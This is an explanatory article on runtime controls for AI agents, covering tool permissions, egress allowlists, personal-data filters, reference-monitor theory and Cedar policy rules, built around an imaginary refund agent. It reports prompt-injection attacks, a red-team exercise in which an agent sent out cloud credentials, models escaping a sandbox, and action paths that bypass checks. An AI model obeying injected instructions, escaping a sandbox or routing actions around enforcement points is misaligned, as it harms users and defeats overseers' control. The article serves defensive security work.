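# Runtime enforcement of AI tool use: tool permissions, network limits and personal-data checks

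## From a model's decision to its effect

Runtime enforcement means checking an AI agent's actions as the agent takes them, using software outside the model that can stop an action before it has any effect. A language model on its own only produces text, but companies now connect models to payment systems, customer databases and command lines, where that text can move money or delete a file. This change has been quick. Anthropic says in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that a year earlier it would have refused to give its Claude models enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Controls for this risk include tool permissions, limits on network destinations, and filters for personal data, meaning information that identifies a person, such as a name, an address or an account number.

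An *agent* is a language model that a program, the *harness*, runs in a loop. In each round, the model chooses an action, and the harness turns the model's output into that action and returns the result. To act, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. A *tool server* is a program that offers such functions to agents, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

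### One refund, step by step

An imaginary online shop uses an agent for customer service. The agent has three tools, for looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending emails. A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for her $38 back.

The harness assembles the model's input from the shop's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), the customer's message, and a description of the three tools. The model first writes a call to look up the order, and the result confirms a kettle at $38. It then writes a second call:

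`issue_refund(order_id="4417", amount=38.00)`

The line is only text, and no money moves unless the harness acts on it. The harness parses the line, matches the name to a tool and sends the request to the tool server. The server holds the credentials for the shop's payment account, so the model never needs to see them. It instructs the payment company to return the $38 and changes the order record from "paid" to "refunded." The server then sends a confirmation, which the harness adds to the model's input, and the model writes a call to email the customer.

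The *request path* is the route from the model's output to the changed record and back, and an *enforcement point* is a place on that path where software can stop the action. A tool permission acts between the harness and the tool server, often in a *gateway*, a server that checks each call passing through it. There, a *policy engine* compares the function name and its arguments with the shop's written rules and returns allow or deny. The shop might permit refunds of up to $50, and only on orders that belong to the customer in the conversation.

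A network limit acts later, where traffic leaves the environment in which the agent runs. Engineers call this outgoing traffic *egress* and the list of permitted destinations an *allowlist*. The shop's allowlist would hold the payment company, the mail provider and little else. The personal-data filter checks content. In the refund agent's case, it can check the order record when the lookup returns it, so that a card number never enters the model's input, and the email before it goes out.

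Tool permissions, network limits and personal-data checks cannot replace one another. A permission that checks only function names and amounts will allow an email containing a stranger's home address. The network limit will allow a $3,800 refund because the payment company is on the allowlist. Position also matters because, as Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) stress in *guardscope*, a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed.

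### What a model tends to do and what it can do

Anthropic sorts the risks into misuse by the user, misbehavior by the model, and attacks from outside, any of which can lead to a wrong refund. A customer might persuade the agent to give her a refund she is not owed. The model might misread the order, or pursue its goal in a way that nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox (an environment that limits a program's files, processes and network) to complete a task.

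The outside attack most specific to agents is *prompt injection*, in which instructions placed in content the agent reads change what it does. The attacker does not need to talk to the agent. In the shop, someone could type instructions into the delivery note on an order form, and the lookup tool could return them weeks later with the rest of the record. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (2026) calls this indirect form the primary threat to coding agents, which read text from code repositories and tool responses that an adversary may have written.

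Developers use training, system prompts and classifiers (models that label a message or an action as safe or unsafe) to shape what an agent tends to do. Tool permissions, sandboxes and network limits are a different kind of defense because they restrict what the agent can do, whatever it tries.

The first kind always misses some harmful actions. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of its input. Training and a system prompt make a harmful tool call less likely but not impossible, and no developer can test every input that might produce one. A classifier computes a score, and someone must choose the score at which it blocks. Because harmful and harmless actions can have similar scores, a threshold strict enough to catch every bad refund would also hold up many good ones.

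Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier approves or blocks actions. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks about 0.4% of benign commands and allows about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic also reports results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts.

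The rise with repetition is expected from simple probability. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1% and *n* at 100, this is about 9.5%. The measured figure is lower, which suggests that the attempts were not independent, though 0.1% is also a rounded number. Repetition still raised the success rate about fiftyfold. The rate over repeated attempts is the more useful one for the shop to plan around, because a fraudster can place a hundred cheap orders with a hundred different delivery notes.

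In some situations, a model's defenses miss nearly every attack. During an internal security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee by email to start Claude Code with a prepared prompt. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials 24 times. The model's defenses depended on the user's intent, and because the user had given the instruction, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. The missing checks were an egress limit, which would have blocked the outside address, and a file boundary, which would have kept the agent from reading the credentials.

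A limit on ability works in such a case because it applies regardless of why the model made the request. If the gateway blocks refunds above $50, it blocks them whether the model is confused, manipulated or correct. But the same rule allows a thousand undeserved refunds of $49, and telling those from deserved ones requires some judgment about the conversation. Anthropic therefore uses both kinds of control and recommends containing the agent through its environment first, then steering its behavior.

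### The reference monitor

The theory behind hard limits dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and commissioned a panel to work out how. Earlier defenses had kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried about a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write programs. It concluded in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) that the defense had to be in whatever controlled the running of those programs. An agent compromised by prompt injection is much like that user, because it has valid access to the shop's tools but serves someone else's purposes.

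The panel's central idea was the *reference monitor*. Every time a program refers to data, to a device or to another program, the monitor compares the reference with a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson drew the list as a matrix with the parties that act in the rows, the things they act on in the columns, and the permitted kinds of access in the cells. For the shop it could look like this:

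| | Order records | Refunds | Outgoing email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agent | read | create, up to $50 | send, to the customer on the order |
| Finance staff | read, change | create, any amount | send |
| Product-description agent | | | |

An empty cell means that access is refused. The agent that writes product descriptions doesn't need access to orders, and nobody has to write a rule to block it.

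Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that a program can alter protects nothing. It must always be invoked. Anderson reasoned that any programs that run without the check become part of the security apparatus, so they must themselves be tamper-proof and open to full analysis. Finally, the mechanism must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) puts the last two requirements more bluntly, saying that the check must apply even to the operating system and that the mechanism must be small enough to prove correct.

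Anderson then compared a commercial system of the day, the Honeywell 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, with the list. The hardware resembled a reference monitor in confining each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check was not always invoked. To read or write a file, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. If the operating system itself is counted as the checking mechanism, that mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. Several teams had also already broken into the system, so it was not protected against tampering.

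*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards institute NIST, still lists the requirements for a reference monitor in almost the same words as in 1972, under control AC-25.

### Refusing by default

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) draws eight design principles from the experience of that period, two of which bear directly on agents. One is *complete mediation*, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. This is close to Anderson's "always invoked," but the paper specifies that the checks must cover startup, fault recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. It also urges caution about storing the result of a check for reuse. Suppose the shop's gateway stores the result "this agent may issue refunds"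 to save time, and a manager withdraws the permission at noon. Unless something updates the stored result, the agent keeps issuing refunds.

*Fail-safe defaults* means basing decisions on permission rather than exclusion, so that lack of access is the starting condition. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965 and later chaired Anderson's panel. They based their argument for it on what happens when someone makes a mistake. If the shop forgets to permit order lookups, the agent fails in its first conversation and someone fixes the rule that morning. If the shop lists forbidden actions instead, and a supplier's update adds a tool that changes a customer's bank details, no rule forbids the new tool. Everything appears to work, and the gap can stay open until someone uses it.

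This principle is now called *deny by default*, which means the system refuses every request unless a rule explicitly permits it. NIST's catalogue applies it to network traffic in control SC-7(5). The current wording, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-7 (05) Boundary Protection*, requires organizations to deny traffic by default and allow it by exception, in both directions, so that only essential and approved connections remain. An older version, preserved in csf.tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception*, applied the rule at "managed interfaces," the controlled points where a system meets other networks. The current version also lets an organization apply it to particular systems, and the machine that runs an agent is an obvious candidate.

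Deny by default applies when the check runs and finds no matching rule. A separate setting determines what happens when the check cannot run, for example because the policy engine has crashed or the gateway cannot reach it. A control *fails open* if the action then proceeds, and *fails closed* if the system refuses the action. Even with a well-written deny-by-default policy, a shop whose check fails open will pay out every refund requested during a ten-minute outage. If the check fails closed, the customer with the cracked kettle has to wait for a refund until the check is running again.

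### Three questions for any deployment

Anderson's requirements translate into questions that anyone can put to a working agent.

With three tools behind one gateway, every action the shop's agent takes may well pass through the check. That would no longer be true if the shop added a fourth tool that let the agent write and run small programs, because such a program could open its own network connection without another tool call. NVIDIA warns that a control on tool calls cannot monitor what happens once a separate program takes over. It therefore recommends limits in the operating system, which cover every program in the sandbox however it started.

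If the agent can write to the settings file that holds the refund limit, it can change the limit. NVIDIA lists blocking agent writes to configuration files, wherever they are stored, as a mandatory control, and would not let a user approve an exception from inside the tool. Only a person editing the file directly should be able to change it.

The rules are easier to verify than the software that applies them. Rules for three tools fit on a page, and another colleague can read them, then request a $51 refund to check whether the gateway refuses it. Across its own products, Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up but a network proxy it had built itself failed, so it advises caution with custom components. Anderson was skeptical even of having experts try to break in, because finding a flaw reveals only that flaw, and finding none does not show that the system is secure.

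## Where a check can sit and which actions it sees

A check's position determines which actions reach it and how much information it receives about each one. A check can sit anywhere from a gateway in front of the tool servers to the operating system kernel.

### Five places for a check

A gateway in front of the tool servers receives each call to them as a structured message and can read the tool's name, its arguments and any identifying data the harness attaches. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a commercial gateway whose rules can also take account of what happened earlier in the same session. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* illustrates the rule language, Cedar, with a refund tool that only a user named John may use, up to a set amount. A gateway runs outside the agent's code, so a manipulated agent has less chance to interfere with it. But the gateway cannot read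 the customer's conversation unless the harness passes it on, and it cannot check actions that bypass it, such as calls to a tool that the harness runs on its own machine.

A gateway alone cannot stop software from bypassing it. With *forced egress*, the network around the agent blocks all outgoing connections except along approved routes, so a program that tries to reach another server directly will fail. Forced egress does not change which details the rules can check in calls that go through the gateway.

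The harness can also check a tool call before sending or running it. The check can then use the tool name, the full arguments and the session, and it covers tools that never touch the network. Claude Code users can register a *hook*, a small program that the harness runs before each tool call. Anthropic lists the tool name, the arguments and a session identifier among the hook's inputs. The same hooks run on tool calls by a sub-agent, a second agent that the first one starts for part of the job. Anthropic warns that one of the filters that choose which commands trigger a hook is best-effort, and tells users to put hard refusals in the permission rules instead.

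A harness check cannot detect what a command does once it is approved. Claude Code applies its permission rules to the text of a command before the command runs. If that text is `python totals.py`, it contains the script's name but not its code, and the approved script can do anything its author wrote it to do.

A policy engine inside the harness process acts at about the same moment, but its rules are written in a separate policy language. It can read only what the harness passes to it. Toyoda and colleagues say this design receives only argument values, not the tool name or session, yet they include a system called Progent in this category and describe its rules as covering tool names too. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* describes another such engine, which receives the user's identity, the tool name, the arguments and some data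 about the call. Anyone choosing an engine therefore has to look up what it receives. Because the engine shares a process with the harness, a fault or break-in in the harness can also affect the check.

The last position is the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. A program must make a *system call* to the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a check at this level on Linux. It uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, to run the check whenever a process starts or ends, opens, reads, writes or deletes a file, or connects to another machine. Such a check can read the file path, the network endpoint, the program's name and which process started it. It does not read file contents or receive the tool name or session. When the shop's agent requests a refund, the kernel handles the same connection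 from the harness to the gateway whether the amount is $38 or $3,800.

### Fifteen paths and eight designs

Toyoda and colleagues systematically worked out which actions each position covers. They compiled a list of *action paths*, the routes by which a model's decision can take effect, from real harnesses. Two AI models proposed their own lists and reviewed the researchers' list. The researchers and models converged on 15 paths, though a list made this way can still miss some.

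They then defined eight designs. One has no control. Three use a gateway: the first covers tool servers that the harness reaches over HTTP, the second adds forced egress, and the third also routes tool servers on the local machine through the gateway. Three use controls inside the harness: its own permission step, that step combined with an HTTP gateway, and an in-process policy engine. The eighth puts the control in the kernel.

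An outcome was derived for each pair of path and design. A path counts as *checked* if it crosses an enforcement point, *prevented* if something outside the written policy blocks it, such as an egress filter, and *bypassed* if neither happens. A few outcomes depend on how the particular deployment is set up.

The table groups paths with the same outcomes and gives the number of paths in brackets. It leaves out the design with no control, where every path counts as bypassed. It also merges the three harness designs because Toyoda and colleagues derive identical outcomes for them.

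| Action paths | HTTP gateway | HTTP gateway, forced egress | Gateway for all tool servers, forced egress | Inside the harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a tool server over HTTP (1) | checked | checked | checked | checked | checked |
| Call to a tool server on the same machine (2) | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool in the harness that changes only memory (1) | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked | bypassed |
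| Program that the harness starts (1) | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked |
| Direct network connection (1) | bypassed | prevented | prevented | bypassed | checked |
| Work passed to another agent (1) | depends | depends | depends | depends | checked |
| Server call made from inside another tool; protocol operations other than tool calls (2) | depends | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
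| Effects of model output without a tool call (1) | bypassed | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Direct operations by the harness; local intermediaries; background processes; requests from a tool server (4) | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Jobs passed to a scheduler or system service (1) | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | depends |
| Paths checked in every deployment | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 13 |

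Of the 15 paths, a plain HTTP gateway checks one, the harness's permission step checks five, and a kernel check always covers 13. The kernel check misses a tool that only changes the harness's memory, because the tool makes no system call that the check could intercept. A scheduled job runs later, in a process that the harness did not start, so the kernel check catches it only if it also covers that process.

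Thirteen is the most a check in this position can cover, but a product checks only the events its developers chose to include. When Toyoda and colleagues ran ActPlane, it covered less than the table shows is possible.

Five paths pass through no check above the kernel, and they make up the last two rows of outcomes. On each path, an action takes effect without a tool call of its own being checked at that moment. The harness's code may act on a file directly, or a service on the same machine may act on the agent's behalf. A background process can keep running after the call that started it has returned, and a scheduler can start work later. A tool server can also send a request back to the harness, which is the opposite of the direction most checks are designed for.

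Toyoda and colleagues mark direct operations as "bypassed" for harness checks, and give Claude Code's built-in file tools as an example. This entry is open to dispute, because it overstates the gap for Claude Code at least. Anthropic says that Claude Code applies its permission rules to every tool before it runs, and it names file reading and editing specifically. The rules examine the request to read a file, but no second check in the harness examines the file operation that follows.

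### What wide coverage gives up

A check in the kernel covers the most actions but has the least information about their purpose, which limits the rules it can enforce. Zheng and colleagues extracted 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. About 17% of these rules concern reasoning or style and leave no trace in the operating system. Another 38% depend on what is written inside files. A check that handles only kernel events can enforce the remaining 45%, such as a ban on deleting anything in a certain directory. It could not enforce the shop's refund limit, because the amount is inside a message.

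Many rules also need translation before a kernel can apply them. For example, a kernel can't apply "Run the full test suite before committing" until someone supplies the command that runs the tests. Of the rules that leave some trace in the system, 74% needed this kind of information about the project or the current task.

Enforcement in the operating system also makes refusals less informative, because a blocked program usually gets only an error code, which doesn't tell the agent what it did wrong. Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with a version that withheld its explanations. The version without explanations still detected 75% of violations, but the agent then complied in only 31% of those cases. With explanations, it complied in 98%. A language model scored these outcomes, and the researchers reviewed a sample by hand.

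Checks on tool calls have the opposite weakness of missing forbidden actions inside programs that look harmless from outside. In the same test, three such checks missed nearly all of these actions, though they did about as well as ActPlane when the forbidden action was itself a tool call. Overall, they detected 34% to 40% of violations, while ActPlane detected 77%. The researchers built the test around the indirect cases, so the difference would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

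A kernel check also has practical drawbacks. It has to run on the same machine as the agent, so a company that rents a hosted agent can't use one. It picks up events from unrelated programs on that machine, which someone has to separate from the agent's. Speed is a smaller concern because an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9%.

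These costs may explain which designs companies have built. Toyoda and colleagues classified several dozen existing systems by design and found that gateways were the largest group, while hardly any systems placed checks at the kernel.

### Combining checks

A combination of checks covers only the paths that at least one of them covers. No check above the kernel covers the five paths in the table's last two rows of outcomes, so combining those checks doesn't cover them either. For example, an organization could run a gateway, a harness permission step and an in-process engine together and still have no check on a background process once the command that started it has returned.

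Extra checks add detail about actions that more than one check sees. On a refund call, the harness can supply the conversation, and the gateway can read the request exactly as it left the harness. A rule that needs to know which customer is talking and which order the request names can use both sources.

Toyoda and colleagues go further and conclude that composition adds detail "but not coverage." This is right for the five paths but too broad as a general statement. Their table shows that a harness check misses direct network connections and that forced egress prevents them, so a deployment with both handles a path that the harness check alone does not. For the harness design that includes an HTTP gateway, the table lists server calls made from inside another tool as bypassed, but for the gateway alone it lists them as "depends." Adding a harness check cannot reduce what the gateway covers,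 so "depends" looks like the better entry for both.

The kernel and the harness complement each other most, because the harness checks the in-memory tools that the kernel misses. Together they cover 14 paths, though coverage of scheduled jobs still depends on the deployment. The harness's information about a task then has to be translated into limits that the kernel can enforce, and proposals differ on who should do this. *AgentKernel* (2026) has software evaluate the request first, using the agent's identity and the source of its input, and produce a list of permitted system calls. The kernel begins enforcing that list before the tool's process starts. *ContractWarden* (2026) has a person approve the limits before an untrusted task begins, which is the slowest of these approaches but the easiest to trust. ActPlane lets the agent write its own rules, since it has already read the project,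 but the agent can only tighten the limits it inherits.

### The refund agent with three remote tools

The harness calls the shop's three original tools over HTTP on remote servers, which is the only type of call a plain gateway checks. If the harness has no built-in tools, and the shop has switched off the protocol features it doesn't use, such as requests from the tool servers back to the harness, a gateway can check everything the agent does.

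The gateway also has the most useful information for this check, because the refund limit depends on an argument in the tool call. To enforce the rule that an order must belong to the customer in the conversation, the harness also has to attach the customer's verified identity to each call. If all requests arrive under one shared account for the agent, the gateway cannot check whether an order belongs to that customer.

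The harness's permission step would cover the same three tools and already has access to the session. The gateway still works if there is a mistake in the harness, and it can serve several agents. Forced egress is worth adding because it enforces the assumption the whole arrangement depends on, that nothing leaves except through approved routes. Without it, a library inside the harness could open its own connection unnoticed.

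A kernel check would add little here. It could confirm that the harness connects only to the gateway, which forced egress already ensures, but it could not tell a good refund from a bad one.

### The same agent with a shell

Suppose the finance team wants weekly refund totals from exported files. The shop gives the agent a *shell*, a tool that runs typed commands on the machine where the harness runs. The gateway still checks refunds, but it receives no information about these commands.

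The harness's permission step can refuse a command, but a command it allows can lead to many actions. *ContractWarden* notes that one accepted tool call can run interpreters and other programs, use temporary files and make direct system calls. *Agent-Warden* (2026) adds that the application's own log may not record these operations, so it might be impossible to reconstruct them afterward.

Forced egress becomes essential, because the exported files contain customers' details and a program can now try to send them somewhere. But it doesn't stop a program from deleting order files or leaving a background process running. Preventing those actions requires limits in the operating system, where NVIDIA would also put them. The gateway is still needed because neither of these controls can read a refund amount.

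So the shop now needs the gateway for refunds, forced egress for the network and operating-system limits for files and processes. The permission step is also useful because it can refuse a command before anything starts and give a reason. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, accepts a reference monitor made of several enforcement points like these, provided that together they cover every action relevant to security and nothing can bypass them. The shop's refund server must therefore accept requests only from the gateway. Otherwise, a program started from the shell could request a refund that is never checked against the $50 rule.

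Operating-system limits restrict only the processes they surround. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start, but its file tools, local tool servers and hooks run outside the sandbox. The University of Vermont notes in its Claude Code guidance that the file tools and the shell reach the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. For example, a sandbox setting that blocks reading a directory does not stop the built-in file-reading tool. Anthropic's remedy is to run the whole Claude Code process inside a container or virtual machine, which puts all of these components behind one boundary.

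More simply, the shop could replace the shell with a fourth remote tool that returns the weekly total. Every action would again be an HTTP tool call, so the gateway alone would cover them all.

### A checked action can still get the wrong answer

Toyoda and colleagues use "checked" to mean only that an action crosses an enforcement point. Their analysis does not measure whether the control then decides correctly. Most of the table is also derived rather than tested, since their experiments exercised four of the 15 paths.

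AWS's refund example contains a small error of this kind. The requirement says refunds are "limited to $500 or less," but the rule permits only amounts below 500. If someone requests a refund of exactly $500 through the gateway, the policy engine evaluates the request as designed and the gateway refuses it, even though the business meant to allow it.

A check can also err by allowing far too much. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* covers the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, which Toyoda and colleagues used as a gateway in their experiments. If no policies are loaded, the toolkit's policy engine allows every action, and each one would still count as checked. Correctly loaded rules can still miss harmful combinations of actions. In Microsoft's example, an agent may read a database and send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The toolkit lets the agent read the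 customer list and post it to a public channel because each step is permitted on its own.

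## Writing tool permissions that deny by default

Products differ in what they do when nobody has written any rules. Microsoft's toolkit allows every action, while AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, denies every action if its policy engine has no policies, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*. The policy engine became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Denying by default is safer, but a single careless rule can remove that protection.

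### From a list of tools to a set of permissions

Writing the permissions starts with listing every tool the agent can reach, including tools nobody asked for. A tool server often offers more functions than one job needs. For example, the server that sends the shop's emails might also be able to read the inbox, delete messages and set up forwarding.

The next step is to remove any tool the task does not require. The refund agent needs to look up orders, issue refunds and send emails, so the shop should disconnect the rest. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* lists blanket access to every available tool as a common mistake. It adds that an agent with hundreds of tools is more likely to pick the wrong one, so a shorter list also helps the agent choose correctly.

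Each remaining tool then gets its own permission, which names the tool and who may use it. With one permission per tool, a colleague can compare the rules with the inventory line by line.

Permissions should also limit a tool's arguments. A refund amount needs a lower bound as well as an upper one, because "at most 50" also allows -50. If an argument has only a few valid values, the rule can list them, as in AWS's *Common policy patterns*, where a shipping tool accepts only three countries. Free text is much harder to constrain. AgentCore's rules can match text only with simple wildcards, according to AWS's *Limitations*, so a permission can restrict who receives an email but can do little to restrict its contents.

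The permission must also depend on who the user is, and the user's identity has to come from a source the model cannot change. When a customer logs in, the login service issues a signed token that identifies her. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* contrasts this token with the tool call's arguments, which the model writes. If the refund tool took the customer's identity as an argument, a prompt injection could replace it with someone else's.

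Usernames are poor identifiers even when they come from the token. In an example from Cedar's security guidance, an employee called Alice leaves, and a new Alice takes over her username and gains any permissions that nobody removed. The guidance recommends permanent IDs that are never reused.

Knowing the customer's identity does not show that order 4417 belongs to them. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, an AgentCore rule can read the tool's arguments and the caller's token data, but not the shop's order records. The refund server has those records, so the ownership check belongs there, provided that each call passes the customer's identity to the server.

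The shop should test every permission with one request that ought to succeed and several that ought to fail. The failing requests should include the wrong user, a missing argument, an unlisted tool and an amount just over the limit. A request exactly at the limit is also worth adding. AWS recommends running new rules in log-only mode on live traffic before enforcing them, and removing unused permissions every quarter.

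### A hidden tool still needs a check

When an agent requests the list of available tools from AgentCore's gateway, the gateway omits any tool that the current rules would always deny. AWS argues that the agent then cannot attempt to call those tools, because it has no information about them.

Leaving a tool off the list doesn't guarantee that the model won't try to call it, because the list is only part of the model's input and the model can write any tool name. It might guess a common name such as `cancel_order`, or copy one from an old conversation or an injected instruction. The list can also be out of date if someone has withdrawn a permission since the agent fetched the list.

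Hiding also works only for whole tools. The refund tool has to stay on the list because some refunds are allowed, so only a check on the call can refuse the $3,800 refund. AgentCore checks every call, whether or not it has filtered the list, and AWS requires the gateway to have separate permissions for filtering the list and checking calls. Filtering is still useful because it keeps the agent from planning to use tools it cannot call.

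### How Cedar reaches a decision

AgentCore's rules are written in Cedar, which treats each request as a question with four parts: may this *principal* take this *action* on this *resource* in this *context*? The gateway fills in the parts from the login token and the tool call. AWS's *Policy Overview* illustrates this with a refund of $450:

| Part of the request | Where the gateway gets it | Value in the example |
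|---|---|---|
| Principal | user ID in the login token | `user-123` |
| Action | tool name in the call | `RefundTool__process_refund` |
| Resource | the gateway that received the call | the refund gateway |
| Context | arguments in the call | order 12345, amount 450 |

The gateway attaches other details from the token, such as a username or a role, to the principal as *tags*.

Every Cedar rule is either a `permit` or a `forbid`. For each request, the engine evaluates the rules separately, and each one comes out true, false or as an error. Cedar's documentation then gives the procedure for combining them:

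1. If any `forbid` is true, deny the request.
2. Otherwise, if at least one `permit` is true, allow it.
3. Otherwise, deny it.

The order of the rules in the file doesn't matter. A `forbid` can have an `unless` clause that lists exceptions, but a request that falls under an exception still needs a `permit`.

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) introduced Cedar, a language designed to be fast and easy to analyze. It has no loops, and AWS says evaluation time usually grows in proportion to the size of the input. AWS does not give a measured time, so a team that needs one would have to time its own gateway, including the network trip to it.

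### Five refund requests

AWS's refund example allows only a user named John to issue refunds, and only below $500. With the long identifiers shortened, the rule is:

```
permit (
  principal is OAuthUser,
  action == Action::"process_refund",
  resource == Gateway::"refund-gateway"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
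};
```

If this is the gateway's only rule, five requests come out as follows:

| Request | Evaluation of the rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| John refunds $450 | true | allow |
| John refunds $500 | false, because 500 is not less than 500 | deny |
| Maria refunds $450 | false, because the username differs | deny |
| John calls `change_bank_details` | false, because the rule names another tool | deny |
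| John requests a refund with no amount | error, because there is nothing to compare with 500 | deny |

Cedar denies Maria's refund and the change of bank details because no `permit` policy applies to them. It denies the $500 refund for the same reason, although the business meant to allow it. Replacing `<` with `<=` corrects this.

Units can cause a similar mistake. If the shop's refund tool takes amounts in cents, a limit of `amount <= 50` would block every refund above 50 cents. If the tool takes amounts like 38.00, AgentCore converts them to Cedar's decimal type, which uses its own comparison functions instead of `<`.

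AWS also provides software that analyzes rules mathematically. It can find a condition that no request can meet, such as one requiring a customer to be in both the gold and the platinum tier. It can also compare two versions of a rule set. In AWS's example, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and an edit narrows the exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. The new version allows an order of 73 limited-edition items that the old one blocked, even though the added condition makes the rule look stricter.

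No such analysis would catch the $500 mistake, because the rule is logically sound and conflicts only with the written requirement. Catching it requires a test at exactly $500.

### When a rule produces an error

Cedar skips any rule that produces an error and decides using the rest. Skipping a `permit` is safe, as the refund with no amount shows, but skipping a `forbid` can allow a request that the rule was meant to block.

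Suppose the shop permits refunds of up to $50 and adds a `forbid` that applies unless `context.input.destination == "original_card"`. If the model omits the optional destination argument, the `forbid` produces an error and Cedar skips it. The `permit` still applies, so the gateway allows the refund, and the money goes to the refund server's default destination.

The repair is to check first that the argument exists:

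```
unless {
  context.input has destination &&
  context.input.destination == "original_card"
}
```

When the destination is missing, the part before `&&` is false, so Cedar does not evaluate the rest. The exception then does not apply, and the `forbid` blocks the refund. One Cloud Please, a blog about cloud computing, recommends the same fix for a rule that reads an optional network setting. It also suggests always supplying the setting, or having the application refuse any request whose evaluation returns an error. The shop could also move the requirement into the `permit`, where an error leads to a refusal.

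Cedar's designers considered denying every request when any rule fails, but decided against it because an application that works with 100 rules could suddenly refuse everything when someone adds a faulty 101st. This is a good reason for skipping a broken `permit`, since the other rules still apply. It is less convincing for a `forbid`, whose author wanted certain requests refused and would probably prefer an interruption to having them allowed unnoticed. Cedar reports the errors along with its decision, so an application can be stricter, but its developers have to add that check themselves.

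Checking rules against a *schema*, a description of the tools and their arguments, prevents most of these errors. Cedar's validator flags optional arguments that a rule uses without first checking that they exist. AgentCore runs this check every time someone saves a rule, according to AWS's *Policy create and update*. Teams that run Cedar in their own software have to set up the check themselves. AgentCore builds the schema from the tool server's description of its arguments, so the check relies on that description being correct.

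A `forbid` is easy to get wrong, as an example on the same AWS page shows. The rule is meant to block refunds above 1,000, but it reads `context.amount`, and AgentCore stores arguments under `context.input`. According to AWS's description of the schema, the check should reject this rule. Without the check, the rule would produce an error on every refund and never block one.

A misspelled tool name has a similar effect. The refund tool's name has two underscores in some places on AWS's pages and three in others. A `forbid` with the wrong name blocks nothing and gives no sign of it, whereas someone soon notices the same mistake in a `permit` because it allows nothing.

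### How one broad permit reverses the default

*Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, an AWS tutorial reposted by HKU SPACE, describes an insurance company whose customers may view their own claims but not a summary of everyone's. It enforces this with two rules. The first is a baseline `permit` that, as the tutorial acknowledges, would on its own let every authenticated user call any tool on the gateway. The second is a `forbid` that blocks customers from the summary tool.

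The engine still denies by default, but this no longer has any effect because every request now matches a `permit`. Only the `forbid` rules restrict access, which is the approach Saltzer and Schroeder warned against. Every customer can call any tool the company connects later, and customers can also read the summary if the `forbid` contains a misspelling or produces an error.

The fix is to replace the baseline with one `permit` for each tool that customers need, and to add a separate `permit` that allows only claims adjusters and administrators to access the summary. This takes more rules, which is presumably why the tutorial used a shortcut.

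In strict validation mode, AgentCore rejects rules that its analysis flags as overly permissive, and the shortcut of a `permit` for everyone and everything looks like a clear case. In lenient mode, it accepts any rule that fits the schema.

Explicit `forbid` rules are still useful when permissions are narrow. AWS's patterns include one that stops every tool call during an emergency, one that suspends a single faulty tool, and one that blocks a compromised account. Each overrides the existing `permit` rules, so nobody has to find and edit them.

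### Tools without a rule in GitLab

GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a trial feature of its platform for storing and reviewing code. An administrator sets each tool to run freely, to ask the user first, or to be unavailable. Unlike a system that denies by default, GitLab lets a tool run without asking if nobody has configured a rule for it at any level.

The same page has a table of defaults that lets tools read data freely but requires approval before they write or delete it. The page does not reconcile the two statements. Perhaps the table covers tools GitLab has put in those categories, and any other tool is allowed. An administrator who wants to deny by default should set a rule for every tool and check what happens when a new one is added.

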